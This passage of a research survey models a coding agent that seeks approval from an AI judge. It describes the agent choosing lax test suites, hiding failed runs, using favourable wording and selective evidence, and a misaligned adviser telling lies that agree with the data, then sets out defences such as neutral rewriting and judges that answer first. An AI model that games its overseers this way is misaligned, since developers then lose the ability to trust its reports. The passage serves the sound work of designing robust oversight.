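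Verifiable results can also replace commitment. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender that privately runs as many experiments as it can and shows only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many it ran. The sender can still get its full persuasion payoff in equilibrium if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response bad enough for the sender to deter it from deviating. Such a response always exists if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state.

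In the running example, suppose that after each test run the agent has an even chance of being able to run another, and that it shows a pass whenever it gets one. A suite that 3/7 of unsound changes pass on a single run would then be too lax, so the agent chooses a stricter suite, which each unsound change has a 27% chance of passing per run. The chance that an unsound change passes at least once is again 3/7. The judge knows that the agent may be hiding failures, but its posterior after a pass is still one half, so it accepts.

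Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a less favourable result for the sender. In their model, the sender commits to a public experiment and can then run more in secret. The sender's payoff stays below the commitment level in every equilibrium if the receiver knows little about the number of secret experiments and the sender could gain by selectively showing extra results after the public one. The coding agent can't gain this way, because the judge already accepts the change after a pass and is certain that it is unsound after a failure. So secret test runs probably don't bring the agent's payoff below 0.6.

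Commitment is more valuable in some problems than in others. Kamenica and Lin link its value to randomisation, and conclude that a school that values commitment to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students of equal ability. The coding agent's scheme is unfair in this sense because it passes some unsound changes and fails others that are just as bad. Kamenica and Lin also find that when the receiver has two actions, commitment has no value to the sender in at least a quarter of cases, under one broad way of drawing preferences at random.

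Some research supplies the missing commitment in other ways. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), a sender can reach the persuasion payoffs by committing to payments instead of a reporting rule. In experiments with language models, researchers have written the reporting rule into the receiver's prompt. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the sender describes the rule in conversation. A real judge should treat that description as cheap talk unless something holds the sender to it.

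A more basic objection, which Eric Neyman raised in reply to Tadepalli, is that developers choose the AI's reward. If an AI may withhold part of what it knows, developers can penalise it heavily for not reporting the whole state. Making the report true is the harder problem, and Bayesian persuasion assumes that the report is true. Neyman also thought that listing all the possible states in advance would usually be impossible in practice.

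The objection is right about what the model leaves out. A scheme that passes 3/7 of unsound changes is a problem only once the test results are genuine, and a developer who can't rely on that has a more urgent problem. But a developer who controls the reward still can't easily penalise withholding, because they would have to recognise an incomplete report. For the coding agent, that means knowing which bugs the chosen test suite could not find. If the reward instead depends on the judge's verdict, as it does when developers use an AI judge to train the agent, the developer's own design gives the agent its incentive to get changes accepted.

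## Protecting the judge from wording and selective evidence

A judge that starts from the right prior and updates by Bayes' rule loses nothing, on average, by reading what the agent sends. Wording can undermine that guarantee through framing, which is presentation that does not depend on the state but still shifts the judge's prior. For example, an agent could open every pull request, sound or unsound, with "routine maintenance of well-tested code". The phrase contains no test result, but it may still raise the judge's initial confidence in the change.

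Language models working for an interested party seem to reframe facts more readily than they omit them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) compared summaries that 12 model configurations wrote with and without an institutional goal, such as raising enrolment. Each of the 160 scenarios supplied three favourable and three adverse facts. When given a goal, all 12 described the facts in more favourable language and tended to put the favourable ones earlier, but they rarely left any out. Llama 3.1 8B tilted its selection of facts the most, but only by about one fact in every eleven summaries. A summary has room for all six facts, whereas a coding agent reporting on thousands of log lines must leave most of them out, so selection probably matters more in the agent's reports.

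### A prior that wording can move

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, add framing to Bayesian persuasion. Before it learns the state, the sender picks a framing c, which gives the judge a subjective prior μ_c. The sender can choose c, but it can't change how the judge reacts to it. The sender also commits to a signaling scheme π, where π(s|ω) is the probability of message s in state ω. After message s, the judge's posterior for state ω is proportional to

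μ_c(ω) × π(s|ω).

The states still occur with their true probabilities, so the sender's expected payoff depends on the true prior, while the judge decides using the framed prior. If the sender chose its wording after seeing the state, the wording would be another message and would belong in π.

Suppose the coding agent's wording raises the judge's prior from the correct 0.3 to 0.4. The agent again chooses a test suite that passes every sound change and a share x of the unsound ones. After a pass, the judge's posterior is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6x), which is at least 1/2 if x is at most 2/3. Without framing, the limit was 3/7, and the judge accepted 60% of the agent's changes.

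Since 70% of the changes are actually unsound, the judge now accepts 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77%, of them. It believes that half of the accepted changes are sound, but the true share is 39%. Its payoff is 0.3 − 0.47, or about −0.17, whereas it would get 0 if it ignored the agent and rejected everything.

The wording alone would not change the judge's decision, because a judge with a prior of 0.4 and no evidence still rejects. The agent gains because the higher prior lets it use a laxer test suite. The table shows the result for other priors.

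| Judge's prior after framing | Unsound changes that pass | Submissions accepted | Accepted changes that are sound | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 48% | 63% | 0.125 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 43% | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 54% | 68% | 44% | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 77% | 39% | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 30% | −0.4 |

A prior that is too low helps the judge because it works like a stricter threshold. A developer can therefore offset framing by raising the threshold. Wording that moves the prior from 0.3 to 0.4 multiplies the judge's odds (the probability of sound divided by the probability of unsound) by 14/9. If testing shows that no wording has a larger effect, the developer can require a posterior of 0.61 instead of 0.5, which returns the judge's payoff to zero.

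### What the theorems mean for a judge's designer

In some systems the developer dictates the tests and the agent controls only the description. Suppose the required suite lets half of the unsound changes through. At a prior of 0.3, the posterior after a pass is 0.46, so the judge rejects everything. At a prior of one third the posterior is exactly one half, and the judge accepts 65% of submissions. Dütting and colleagues use nearly the same numbers for a prosecutor whose style of argument moves a court's prior for guilt from 0.33 to one third. Convictions jump from none to about two thirds. (The printed example swaps the guilty and innocent cases, but its numbers are right with the roles reversed.)

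Such jumps are typical when the signaling scheme is fixed. Dütting and colleagues prove that if some message has a positive probability in every state, then for almost all payoffs the sender's payoff is discontinuous in the framed prior. So even if wording moves the judge's stated probability by only three points, a developer can't conclude that it is harmless. The developer has to test whether the wording changes verdicts when the evidence leaves the judge close to its threshold.

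Wording can't sway the judge when the evidence is conclusive. If no unsound change can pass the check, the judge's posterior that a passing change is sound is 1 for any prior above zero.

For a fixed scheme, finding the best framed prior is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The proof starts from a hard problem, the Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy before facing a follower of unknown type. The framed prior corresponds to the leader's strategy and each message to a follower type.

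This offers a designer little protection. The hard cases require many states, actions and messages, whereas an agent facing an accept-or-reject judge only has to push one number past one third. It can also try a list of phrasings and keep the best. Another result helps the tester as much as the agent. Under a given scheme, a random mixture of framings never beats the best single one, so a developer can test phrasings one at a time.

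When the sender chooses the wording and the scheme together, its best payoff varies continuously with the framed prior, without jumps (as long as that prior rules out no state), as in the table above. An agent that slightly misjudges how much its wording will move the judge can allow for the error with a slightly stricter suite and lose only a little, so keeping the judge's exact susceptibility secret is a weak defence. For the developer, continuity means that halving the shift roughly halves the loss, and that any shift, however small, causes some loss.

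The joint problem is also computationally easier. If wording could induce any prior and the sender's payoff depended only on the judge's action, as the coding agent's does, an algorithm could find the exact optimum in polynomial time. When wording can induce only a limited range of priors, Dütting and colleagues give a quasi-polynomial approximation scheme, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. It tries every prior whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n and solves a linear program for the best signaling scheme at each. The sender does at least as well as at the true optimum, but the judge may lose up to ε by following a recommendation.

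The required n is about 4 ln|A|/ε², where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and an ε of 0.1, n is roughly 280, which is manageable when there are two states but impractical when there are many. The theorem therefore shows that the joint problem is not of the hardest kind, but it does not give a practical method for solving it.

### Measuring how far wording moves a judge

Applying any of this requires knowing how each wording changes the judge's beliefs. Dütting and colleagues tested whether language models can estimate this. They invented an outdoor-clothing brand that wants to sell to people who care mostly about looks. Each product is either chic or functional, and either durable or not, which gives four states. The slogan and product description are the framing. The signals are an advertisement with a discount, an advertisement without one, and no advertisement.

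The researchers began with the text that Patagonia uses for its outerwear. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each made ten estimates of what such a customer would believe about the products after reading it. The researchers also asked 55 people to compare the four states in pairs, and fitted a statistical model to turn the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human average. Claude's were further off but ranked the states in the same order.

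The researchers then had each model rewrite the text repeatedly. After every rewrite, GPT-5.2 estimated the new belief, a program calculated the best discount policy for that belief, and a language model scored the text for accuracy. The researchers rated each text by multiplying the brand's expected payoff by the accuracy score. Both models improved on the original, and Claude's best text scored higher than GPT-5.2's, but neither reached the score that would be possible if wording could induce any belief.

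Nobody showed the rewritten texts to people, so the only evidence of improvement is GPT-5.2's estimates. The human raters also guessed what a described customer would think rather than reporting their own beliefs. These gaps matter less with an AI judge because the sender can query the same model, and Dütting and colleagues call the approximation "essentially exact" in that case.

A developer can run the same measurement before deployment by giving the judge identical evidence under different descriptions. The developer first has to subtract the judge's ordinary variation between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) does this for the wording of the judge's instructions, comparing how much each of 25 judges agrees with itself when the instructions are reworded and when they stay the same. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the most affected task and 0.057 on the next.

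### Readers who ask why something was left out

An agent that describes its work neutrally can still choose which facts to include. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that sees every feature of a case and shows a reader at most k of them. They compare two kinds of reader. A naive reader updates on the values it sees and treats the choice of features as arbitrary. A sophisticated reader also updates on the fact that the algorithm's rule picked these features for this case.

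In the earlier example, the change has three checks and the judge sees one. A naive judge that sees a pass expects two passes in total, because it counts the one it saw and gives each of the other two checks an even chance of passing. The correct expectation is 1.71 if the agent picks a passing check at random and shows a failure only when every check fails. The table gives the average squared error in the judge's estimate of the number of passes, which is 0.75 when the judge sees no checks.

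| Which result the judge sees | Naive judge's error | Sophisticated judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first check | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A random passing check | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| The first passing check in a fixed order | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Selective evidence hurts the naive judge and helps the sophisticated one, which learns from the checks that the agent skipped. Guo and Spiess show that the gap between the two judges can be arbitrarily large. In a version of their example, a change has either 0 or 9 known bugs and either has documentation or lacks it, with all four combinations equally likely. The report includes only one of the two facts. It includes the documentation status if the change has documentation and no bugs, or bugs and no documentation. Otherwise, it includes the number of bugs. A reader who knows this rule can always work out the missing fact. For instance, a report that documentation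 exists means that there are no bugs.

A naive reader of the same report guesses 4.5 bugs whenever the report omits the number. With documentation counted as 0 or 1, the reader's average squared error over both facts is 10.25. The error would be 0.25 if the report always gave the number of bugs.

Guo and Spiess assume throughout that the algorithm wants the reader to be right. Under that assumption, choosing features case by case works very well even for naive readers. Using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, they measured a naive reader's loss in estimating a home's value and other characteristics, scaled so that the loss was 1 when the reader saw nothing. A good fixed list of ten features reduced the loss to 0.39, and ten features chosen separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. Showing all 43 features gave a loss of 0.24, which is worse than showing the ten chosen for each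 home.

Showing a reader ten features of a home can produce a better estimate of its value than showing 43, because the algorithm has access to the true value and picks the facts that move the reader towards it. An agent with other aims could use the same freedom to mislead a naive judge using only true statements. This would be no harder to compute, because a naive reader's beliefs depend only on the facts it sees, and the agent can try each small set of facts in turn. With a sophisticated reader, finding the best selection rule is NP-hard even when the algorithm may show only one feature.

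Telling a judge to be suspicious of omissions may not be enough, because the judge also needs a good model of how the agent selects evidence. On real housing data, Guo and Spiess's approximation of a sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive reader (0.44 against 0.39 with one feature, where lower is better), though it did better on artificial data that fitted its assumptions. They attribute the difference to a poor fit between the model and the actual homes.

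An omission may also have no single correct reading. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that models with partial or coarse evidence typically have many equilibria, depending on how the receiver interprets messages nobody sends. A developer can reduce this ambiguity by stating a selection rule in advance and checking that the agent follows it.

### Removing the presentation

The most direct defence against framing is to keep the agent's wording away from the judge. If every submission arrives in the same neutral form, the judge's prior may still be wrong, but by the same amount each time, so the developer can measure the error and correct for it.

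Asking the judge to ignore the wording is easier but less reliable. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges' ratings moved towards scores attached to the material, even when the judges were told to disregard those scores. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that instructions and step-by-step reasoning protect the judge only partially or only in some settings.

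Some irrelevant cues do not affect AI judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), sympathy for a party did not affect how language models decided legal cases, though it does sway human judges. Developers should therefore test which cues affect their judge before removing material that might be useful.

*Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) tested how removing style affects judges' accuracy. Four open-weight models produced competing solutions to 220 competition mathematics problems. Another model call rewrote each solution in plain prose, with instructions to preserve the reasoning, the numbers and the length, and the same four models then judged which answer was right. Rewriting kept or raised accuracy in 9 of 12 settings. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.8 percentage points to a gain of 5.7, with an average gain of about 1.4.

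Those solutions differed in style only because different models wrote them, and none was written to win over the judge. The experiment therefore probably understates how much rewriting could help against a sender that is trying to. It also doesn't test whether such a sender could influence the rewriter. The "well-tested" in the coding agent's opening phrase is both a framing and a claim, so a rewriter that keeps all claims will keep it. It is safer to drop any statement the judge can't check, which for a pull request may leave only the code and the reproducible logs.

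### Fixing the format of the evidence

Neutral prose doesn't stop an agent from selecting which evidence to show. To prevent this, the developer can specify facts that every submission must contain. In the example with three checks, a rule that always shows the first one gives both naive and sophisticated judges an error of 0.50, which is lower than without the rule for the naive judge and higher for the sophisticated one. The developer can therefore predict the error without knowing which kind of judge a language model resembles.

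Fixed lists seem to do much worse in the housing data, 0.39 against 0.16, but that difference comes from having a well-meaning selector. When the selector has a stake in the outcome, the disadvantage of a fixed list is smaller. Its main drawback is that the agent can prepare for it by making sure that the first check passes and neglecting the other two. If the judge draws one of the three checks at random after the agent submits its work, the error is still 0.50, but the agent has no reason to favour any of them.

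The supporting material a judge is given can greatly affect its accuracy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs and measured balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. But reference answers did harm when a task had many acceptable outputs, as with summaries, where a reference led the judge to find fault with correct sentences.

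Requiring evidence on both sides ensures that the judge has it, but the judge may still weigh it badly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence even though their instructions allowed a neutral one. In one condition, the judges first listed the evidence for and against the claim. They had usually listed the counterevidence before ruling against it, though two open-weight judges had done so in only 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases, respectively. Where the evidence consists of pass-or-fail results, a short program can combine them by a fixed rule, leaving the judge to assess only what the program can't.

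### A judge that answers first

Instead of cleaning up the submission, a developer can have the judge solve the task and record its own answer before seeing the agent's, then accept the agent's answer only if the two match. The agent's wording can't change an answer the judge has already recorded.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, developed this defence after training models against their own verdicts on school mathematics problems. The models had to answer without working through the problem, which kept their accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel of three that required unanimity still accepted 55% of them.

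A judge told to recompute the answer with the submission in view still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even with the submission visible throughout. Zhou also trained with a reward from a version of this judge that solved each problem without seeing the submission. That version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit.

A judge that accepts only answers exactly matching its own can accept a wrong answer only when its own answer is wrong too. The rate at which it accepts wrong answers is therefore at most its own error rate on those problems. In Zhou's experiment this limit was 7%, and the actual rate was lower because two wrong answers rarely match.

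In the running example, suppose each task has one right answer and the judge finds it with probability s, whether or not the agent does. It accepts a share s of the sound changes and at most 1 − s of the unsound ones, so its payoff is at least

0.3s − 0.7(1 − s) = s − 0.7.

With 93% accuracy, the judge is guaranteed at least 0.23 out of a possible 0.3. Below 70%, it is not guaranteed to do better than it would by rejecting everything. Zhou observed the effect of low accuracy in a programming test that selected the attempt the judge rated highest out of 16. Having the judge answer first reduced the amount by which its pass rate exceeded the true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion.

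Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, asked whether developers use this defence and what happens when the judge is wrong. The defence could apply to 24 configurations in the default templates of eight popular evaluation frameworks, but none used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the submission already in view, which Zhou had found ineffective. All nine contained the same typing error, which showed that they had copied the same prompt.

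Gozel then ran a search in which one model wrote 96 solutions to a programming task over 12 rounds, with the two best-scoring solutions from each round seeding the next. Half of the score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in one of the standard configurations. A separate set of hidden tests, which did not affect the search, checked whether the solutions were correct. The table counts the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, in two runs of each kind.

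| Task | Standard judge | Judge that answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the standard judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having the judge write its own answer before grading solved the problem completely. On the second task, the judge's own answer was wrong because it accepted badly formed inputs, and answering first made the problem worse. In one run, the solutions ended with a hidden-test score of 0.667, the same as the judge's own answer, while the evaluation score was 0.99. In the other run, the hidden-test score recovered to 0.958.

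Zhou's bound allows for this. Two independent mistakes seldom coincide, but a search that keeps whatever matches the judge will find the judge's mistake if there is one. Gozel concludes that the judge's skill at the task limits how well the defence works.

A developer can check this beforehand by having the judge solve some of the tasks and scoring its answers with hidden tests. Gozel did this for pennies, with three attempts per task. Opus solved the interval task once and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task every time. As a standard judge on that task, Haiku gave high scores to only 4 faulty solutions out of 96, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer judge for a given task.

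The probe is not decisive, though, because a success rate of one in three hardly predicts the perfect result on the interval task. In Gozel's setup, the judge solved each task once, before any scoring, and its recorded answer to this one happened to be correct. A different attempt could have been wrong, and the error would have stayed for the whole run. Comparing answers from repeated attempts would catch some such errors, but Gozel found that Opus's wrong answers to this task tended to share one misconception.

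The study covers four small tasks, and two of them showed no gap under any judge. Its author, Gozel, is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Gozel has published the test suites and run records, so others can recompute the counts.

Most real code changes have no single right answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a scoring guide or a set of tests, and leaves this to future work. The coding judge would write tests from the specification before opening the pull request. The agent would then no longer choose the evidence, but a judge that misreads the specification will write tests with the same mistake.

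## Deciding how much information to give an agent that may be misaligned

A developer can limit what an agent sees as well as what it sends. An AI that sees more detail about each case can give better advice, but a misaligned one can use the same detail to do more harm. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) calculates how much detail to give an AI that may be either aligned or misaligned.

In their model, a designer decides which patients receive a risky treatment. The payoffs match the coding judge's, with treatment in place of acceptance: 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. Historical data shows what share of patients in each subgroup, such as an age bracket, need treatment.

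The designer then picks a further attribute for the AI to use, for instance the timing of a patient's irregular heartbeats. The designer knows how common each value of the attribute is, but not how it relates to need. The AI has that information and reports each patient's probability of need, and the designer treats every patient for whom the reported probability is at least one half. An aligned AI aims to maximize the designer's payoff and reports truthfully, while a misaligned AI aims to minimize it and may lie.

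### Lies that agree with the data

The designer can't verify the reported relationship, but can check it against known facts. Fudenberg and Liang call a report admissible if it gives each attribute value its true frequency and implies the right share of patients in need in each subgroup. The misaligned AI can make any admissible report. Lin and Liu's used-car seller faced a similar constraint, because it could change its rule only if the pass rate stayed the same.

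Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats that group and earns 0.4.

In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. The report implies that 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of the population needs treatment, which matches the data, so the lie passes the check. The designer treats the larger group, in which nobody needs treatment, and earns −0.6.

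The check does rule out some lies. To get a share q of patients treated, the AI must report that at least half of them need treatment, so q can be at most twice p, the known share of all patients who need it. When p is 0.3, as in the coding example, the AI can get at most 60% of patients treated, which is also the share of changes that the coding agent could get accepted by choosing its test suite. If the attribute splits the population into 30% and 70%, the AI can't get the larger group treated, because at least 35% of all patients would have to need treatment, but only 30% do.

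### How rare groups limit the damage

For each attribute, the designer's worst-case payoff is what it gets if the true relationship and the AI's report are both as unfavourable as possible, and its best-case payoff is what it gets if both are as favourable as possible. The efficient frontier is the set of payoff pairs for which no other choice of attributes, or random mixture of choices, raises one payoff without lowering the other.

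When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the frontier is a straight line between two points. At the distrust point, the attribute has the same value for everyone, so the AI has no influence. The designer treats nobody, and the best-case and worst-case payoffs are both 0. At the trust point, the attribute isolates a share p of the patients, and the payoffs are p in the best case and −p in the worst. Between these points, the attribute isolates a smaller share q, and the payoffs are q and −q.

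Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will tolerate mistreating at most 10%. The attribute should then isolate 10% of patients, either as one group or as several rarer groups totaling 10%. An aligned AI can use the attribute to get treatment for 10% of patients, all of whom need it, while a misaligned AI can use it to get treatment for 10% who don't. Neither can get the other 90% treated, because that would require at least 45% of the population to need treatment, and the designer knows that only 30% do.

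More detail can add risk without adding benefit. If the AI had attributes detailed enough to single out any patient, the best case would still be 0.3, the same as at the trust point. But a misaligned AI could get 60% of patients treated, none of whom need it, so the worst case would fall from −0.3 to −0.6.

To choose between the points on the frontier, the designer puts a weight m on the worst case and 1 − m on the best case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that m can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. An attribute that isolates a share q is then worth

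(1 − m)q − mq = (1 − 2m)q.

The designer should give the AI information up to the trust point if m is below one half, and no information if m is above one half. An intermediate cap such as 10% makes sense for a designer with a fixed limit on losses, but for one who only maximises this weighted average, it makes sense only when m is exactly one half.

### Why balanced subgroups need a hedge

When between one third and two thirds of a subgroup need treatment, the data rules out fewer lies. In the opening example, where 40% need treatment, the AI can get at most 80% of patients treated. If the attribute isolates less than 20% of the population, the AI can't get everyone else treated, because they make up more than 80%. Once the isolated share reaches 20%, a misaligned AI can get the other 80% treated instead, and the worst case drops from −0.2 to −0.4, because at least 20% of the population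 are treated and need it, while 60% are treated and don't.

The frontier therefore has a third point, the hedge point, where the attribute isolates just under 20%.

| Point | Share isolated | Worst case | Best case | Best choice when m is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | Below 1/3 |

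A designer who moves from distrust to the hedge loses one unit in the worst case for every unit gained in the best case. Moving from the hedge to trust loses two units in the worst case for every unit gained in the best case, so only a designer who is fairly confident in the AI should do it.

How much a hedge gives up depends on the subgroup. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital in which 65% of one subgroup and 52% of another need treatment. Since most patients in both subgroups need it, the default is to treat everyone, and the AI can influence only who goes untreated. The hedge lets the AI affect up to 30% of the first subgroup but only 4% of the second.

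In the first subgroup, hedging lowers the best case only from 0.65 to 0.60 and raises the worst case from −0.35 to 0, so the designer should hedge once m exceeds 1/8. In the second subgroup, hedging gives up nearly all of the AI's help, so it is worthwhile only when m exceeds about 0.48. Once m exceeds one half, the designer should stop using the AI in both subgroups.

### Evidence that can favour treatment but not rule it out

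So far, an attribute could in principle reveal exactly who needs treatment. Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose attributes that are only partly informative, meaning that the patient's probability of needing treatment stays between a lower and an upper bound whatever value the attribute takes.

Suppose again that 30% of patients need treatment, and that m is 0.55. The designer should shut the AI out if attributes are unrestricted, but if they are limited, the designer should set the lower bound at about 0.2, leave the upper bound at 1 and isolate about 12.5% of patients. In the best case, all the isolated patients need treatment, as do 20% of the rest, and the designer earns 0.125.

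In the worst case, the AI gets 12.5% of patients treated, and these patients are as unlikely to need treatment as the bounds allow. One in five of them needs it, so the payoff is 0.125 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.075. The weighted average is 0.45 × 0.125 − 0.55 × 0.075 = 0.015, which is small but positive.

The bounds are lopsided because aligned and misaligned AIs use different evidence. When few patients need treatment, an aligned AI helps by finding those who certainly do, whereas a misaligned AI does the most harm by getting treatment for patients who certainly don't. The bounds therefore allow the AI to see evidence that proves a patient needs treatment, but not evidence that proves a patient doesn't.

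The lower bound reduces how much an aligned AI can help. If every patient has at least a 20% chance of needing treatment, for example, fewer of those in need can belong to the isolated group. When 30% of patients need treatment, the designer should therefore set no lower bound if m is below 0.35. Above 0.35, the best lower bound rises with m, until at about 0.71 the designer should give the AI no information.

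An agent that advises a coding judge might suitably be given a history of each change's successful use in other projects. A long history could show that a change is sound, while a short one would leave its soundness uncertain. A list of known faults would be riskier to give, because a misaligned agent could use it to pick out the worst changes and recommend them.

### Fixing the number of approvals

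The worst lie in the opening example gets more patients treated than need it. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in a revision of *Friend or Foe*, prevent this by setting a treatment quota for each group, so the AI chooses only which patients fill it. With a 40% quota in that example, the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, and the best case stays at 0.4.

The hedge point also disappears. With unrestricted attributes, the frontier is a straight line for every base rate (the share of a group that needs treatment), and each unit of best-case gain lowers the worst case by one unit. The 2025 design can never do better than this one, because here the designer can fix the treated share at whatever level an AI's report would have led to, which leaves a misaligned AI with one less thing to manipulate.

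Limiting the treated share alone doesn't improve the odds, because it shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss equally. The designer also has to limit what the attributes can reveal. Suppose 4/9 of a group need treatment and m is 5/8. Treating 4/9 of the group and leaving the attributes unrestricted gives a weighted payoff of −1/9. Treating 1/6 and setting bounds of 1/3 and 1 gives a best case of 1/6, a worst case of −1/18, and a weighted payoff of 1/36.

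With both controls, the designer should rely on the AI most in groups where the default decision is least certain. In one example, the shares who need treatment are 1/10, 7/10 and 4/9 in three age groups. The designer should stop using the AI in the first group when m reaches about 0.56, in the second at 0.71 and in the third at 0.90. A lower bound can't exceed the group's base rate, so it protects best when that rate is near one half, because even a misaligned AI then has to choose patients who are almost as likely to need treatment as not. In groups where most patients need treatment, the bounds are reversed, and evidence may be decisive against treatment but not for it.

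### A judge that takes advice on a small share of cases

Fudenberg and Liang's theorem can be applied to code review, although their examples are medical. Suppose the coding judge rejects everything by default because only 30% of changes are sound. A second model knows the codebase better and can recommend changes for acceptance, but the developer doesn't know whether this adviser is aligned. For every 1,000 submissions, the developer lets the adviser pick 100 to accept, and the judge rejects the rest. The judge gains 100 points if the adviser is aligned and picks 100 sound changes, but loses 100 points if it is misaligned and picks 100 unsound ones.

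If the judge accepted everything the adviser recommended, an aligned adviser would earn it 300 points, but a misaligned one could recommend all 700 unsound changes. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study advice of this kind, from an adviser that is truthful with a known probability and may otherwise send any message. In the running example, if the adviser is aligned with probability a, following its advice pays when

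0.3a − 0.7(1 − a) > 0,

or when a is above 0.7. With a limit of 300 acceptances per 1,000 or fewer, the possible loss equals the possible gain, so a only has to be above one half.

These thresholds apply when the loss from accepting an unsound change is 1. If the loss is 3, the limited adviser is worth using only when the probability that it is aligned is above three quarters.

Dworczak and Smolin show that a judge with more than two options, such as one choosing how much extra testing to order, is best protected by a trust region, a range of reported probabilities that it takes at face value. The judge treats any report outside the range as if it were at the nearest edge, so a misaligned adviser can never push it past that edge. When the judge can only accept or reject and has no information of its own, the best rule is almost always to trust every report or none.

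An adviser that is probably misaligned can still help if there are many possible answers. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files, and the adviser knows which one and is aligned with probability 0.2. A judge that looks in the file the adviser names will find the bug at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. With two files, the same adviser would be useless. Dworczak and Smolin show that the probability of alignment required for an adviser to help can be as low as one divided by the number of possible answers, but is always at least one half when there are only two.

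### What happens when the assumptions fail

The consistency check is only as reliable as the historical data. Suppose the developer's records say that 46% of changes are sound, when the true figure is 30%. The adviser gets an attribute that isolates 10% of changes, which should limit the loss to 0.1 per submission. But a misaligned adviser can report that none of the isolated changes are sound and that 51% of the others are. This agrees with the records, so the judge accepts 90% of all submissions. In the worst case, 20% of submissions are accepted and sound, 70% are accepted and unsound, and the judge earns −0.5 per submission.

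An honest report would fail the check, because it would imply that only 30% of changes are sound. A developer who rejects every inconsistent report would therefore reject the aligned adviser's report and accept the misaligned one's. It would be better to treat a mismatch as a reason to re-examine the records, especially since the share of sound changes can shift when agents respond to a new standard. A fixed limit on acceptances is safer because it doesn't rely on the records. If the adviser can pick only 10% of submissions, the loss is at most 0.1 whatever the true share is.

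Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the AI knows exactly how the attributes relate to need. A real adviser makes mistakes, which reduce both the harm and the good it can do. These mistakes have much the same effect as limits on what the attributes can reveal. If the limits are equally far from one half, such as 0.1 and 0.9, each unit of best-case gain still comes with one unit of worst-case loss. So a less capable adviser has less effect either way, but the developer needs just as much confidence in its alignment. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats the AI's capabilities as unknown too, so the AI may also pretend to be less capable than it is.

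Both versions of the model pair an aligned AI with the most useful possible attribute, which can overstate the value of consulting an AI. Suppose the attribute that isolates 10% of changes is irrelevant. An aligned adviser reports this, and the judge accepts nothing and earns 0. A misaligned adviser claims that all the isolated changes are sound. Only 30% of them are, so a judge who accepts them earns 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.04.

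If the attribute is equally likely to be irrelevant or perfectly informative, an aligned adviser is worth 0.05 on average and a misaligned one is worth −0.07. The developer should therefore consult the adviser only if the probability that it is aligned is above 58%, rather than 50%.

Most agents probably fall between the two extreme types, as does the coding agent, which only wants acceptance. Given an attribute that isolates 10% of changes, it would get those 10% accepted, and the judge's payoff could be anywhere between the worst and best cases. With finer attributes, it would aim for the 60% ceiling. Fudenberg and Liang prove that an attribute with two values is always enough for the designer, but they note that the reasoning fails if there is a third, partly aligned type, and leave that case to future work.

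*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for degrees of alignment, along with differences in accuracy and in the problems an agent can solve. A principal would be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if their values were almost perfectly aligned. This requirement is strict because it covers every possible decision, so a developer has good reason to assess each type of decision separately.

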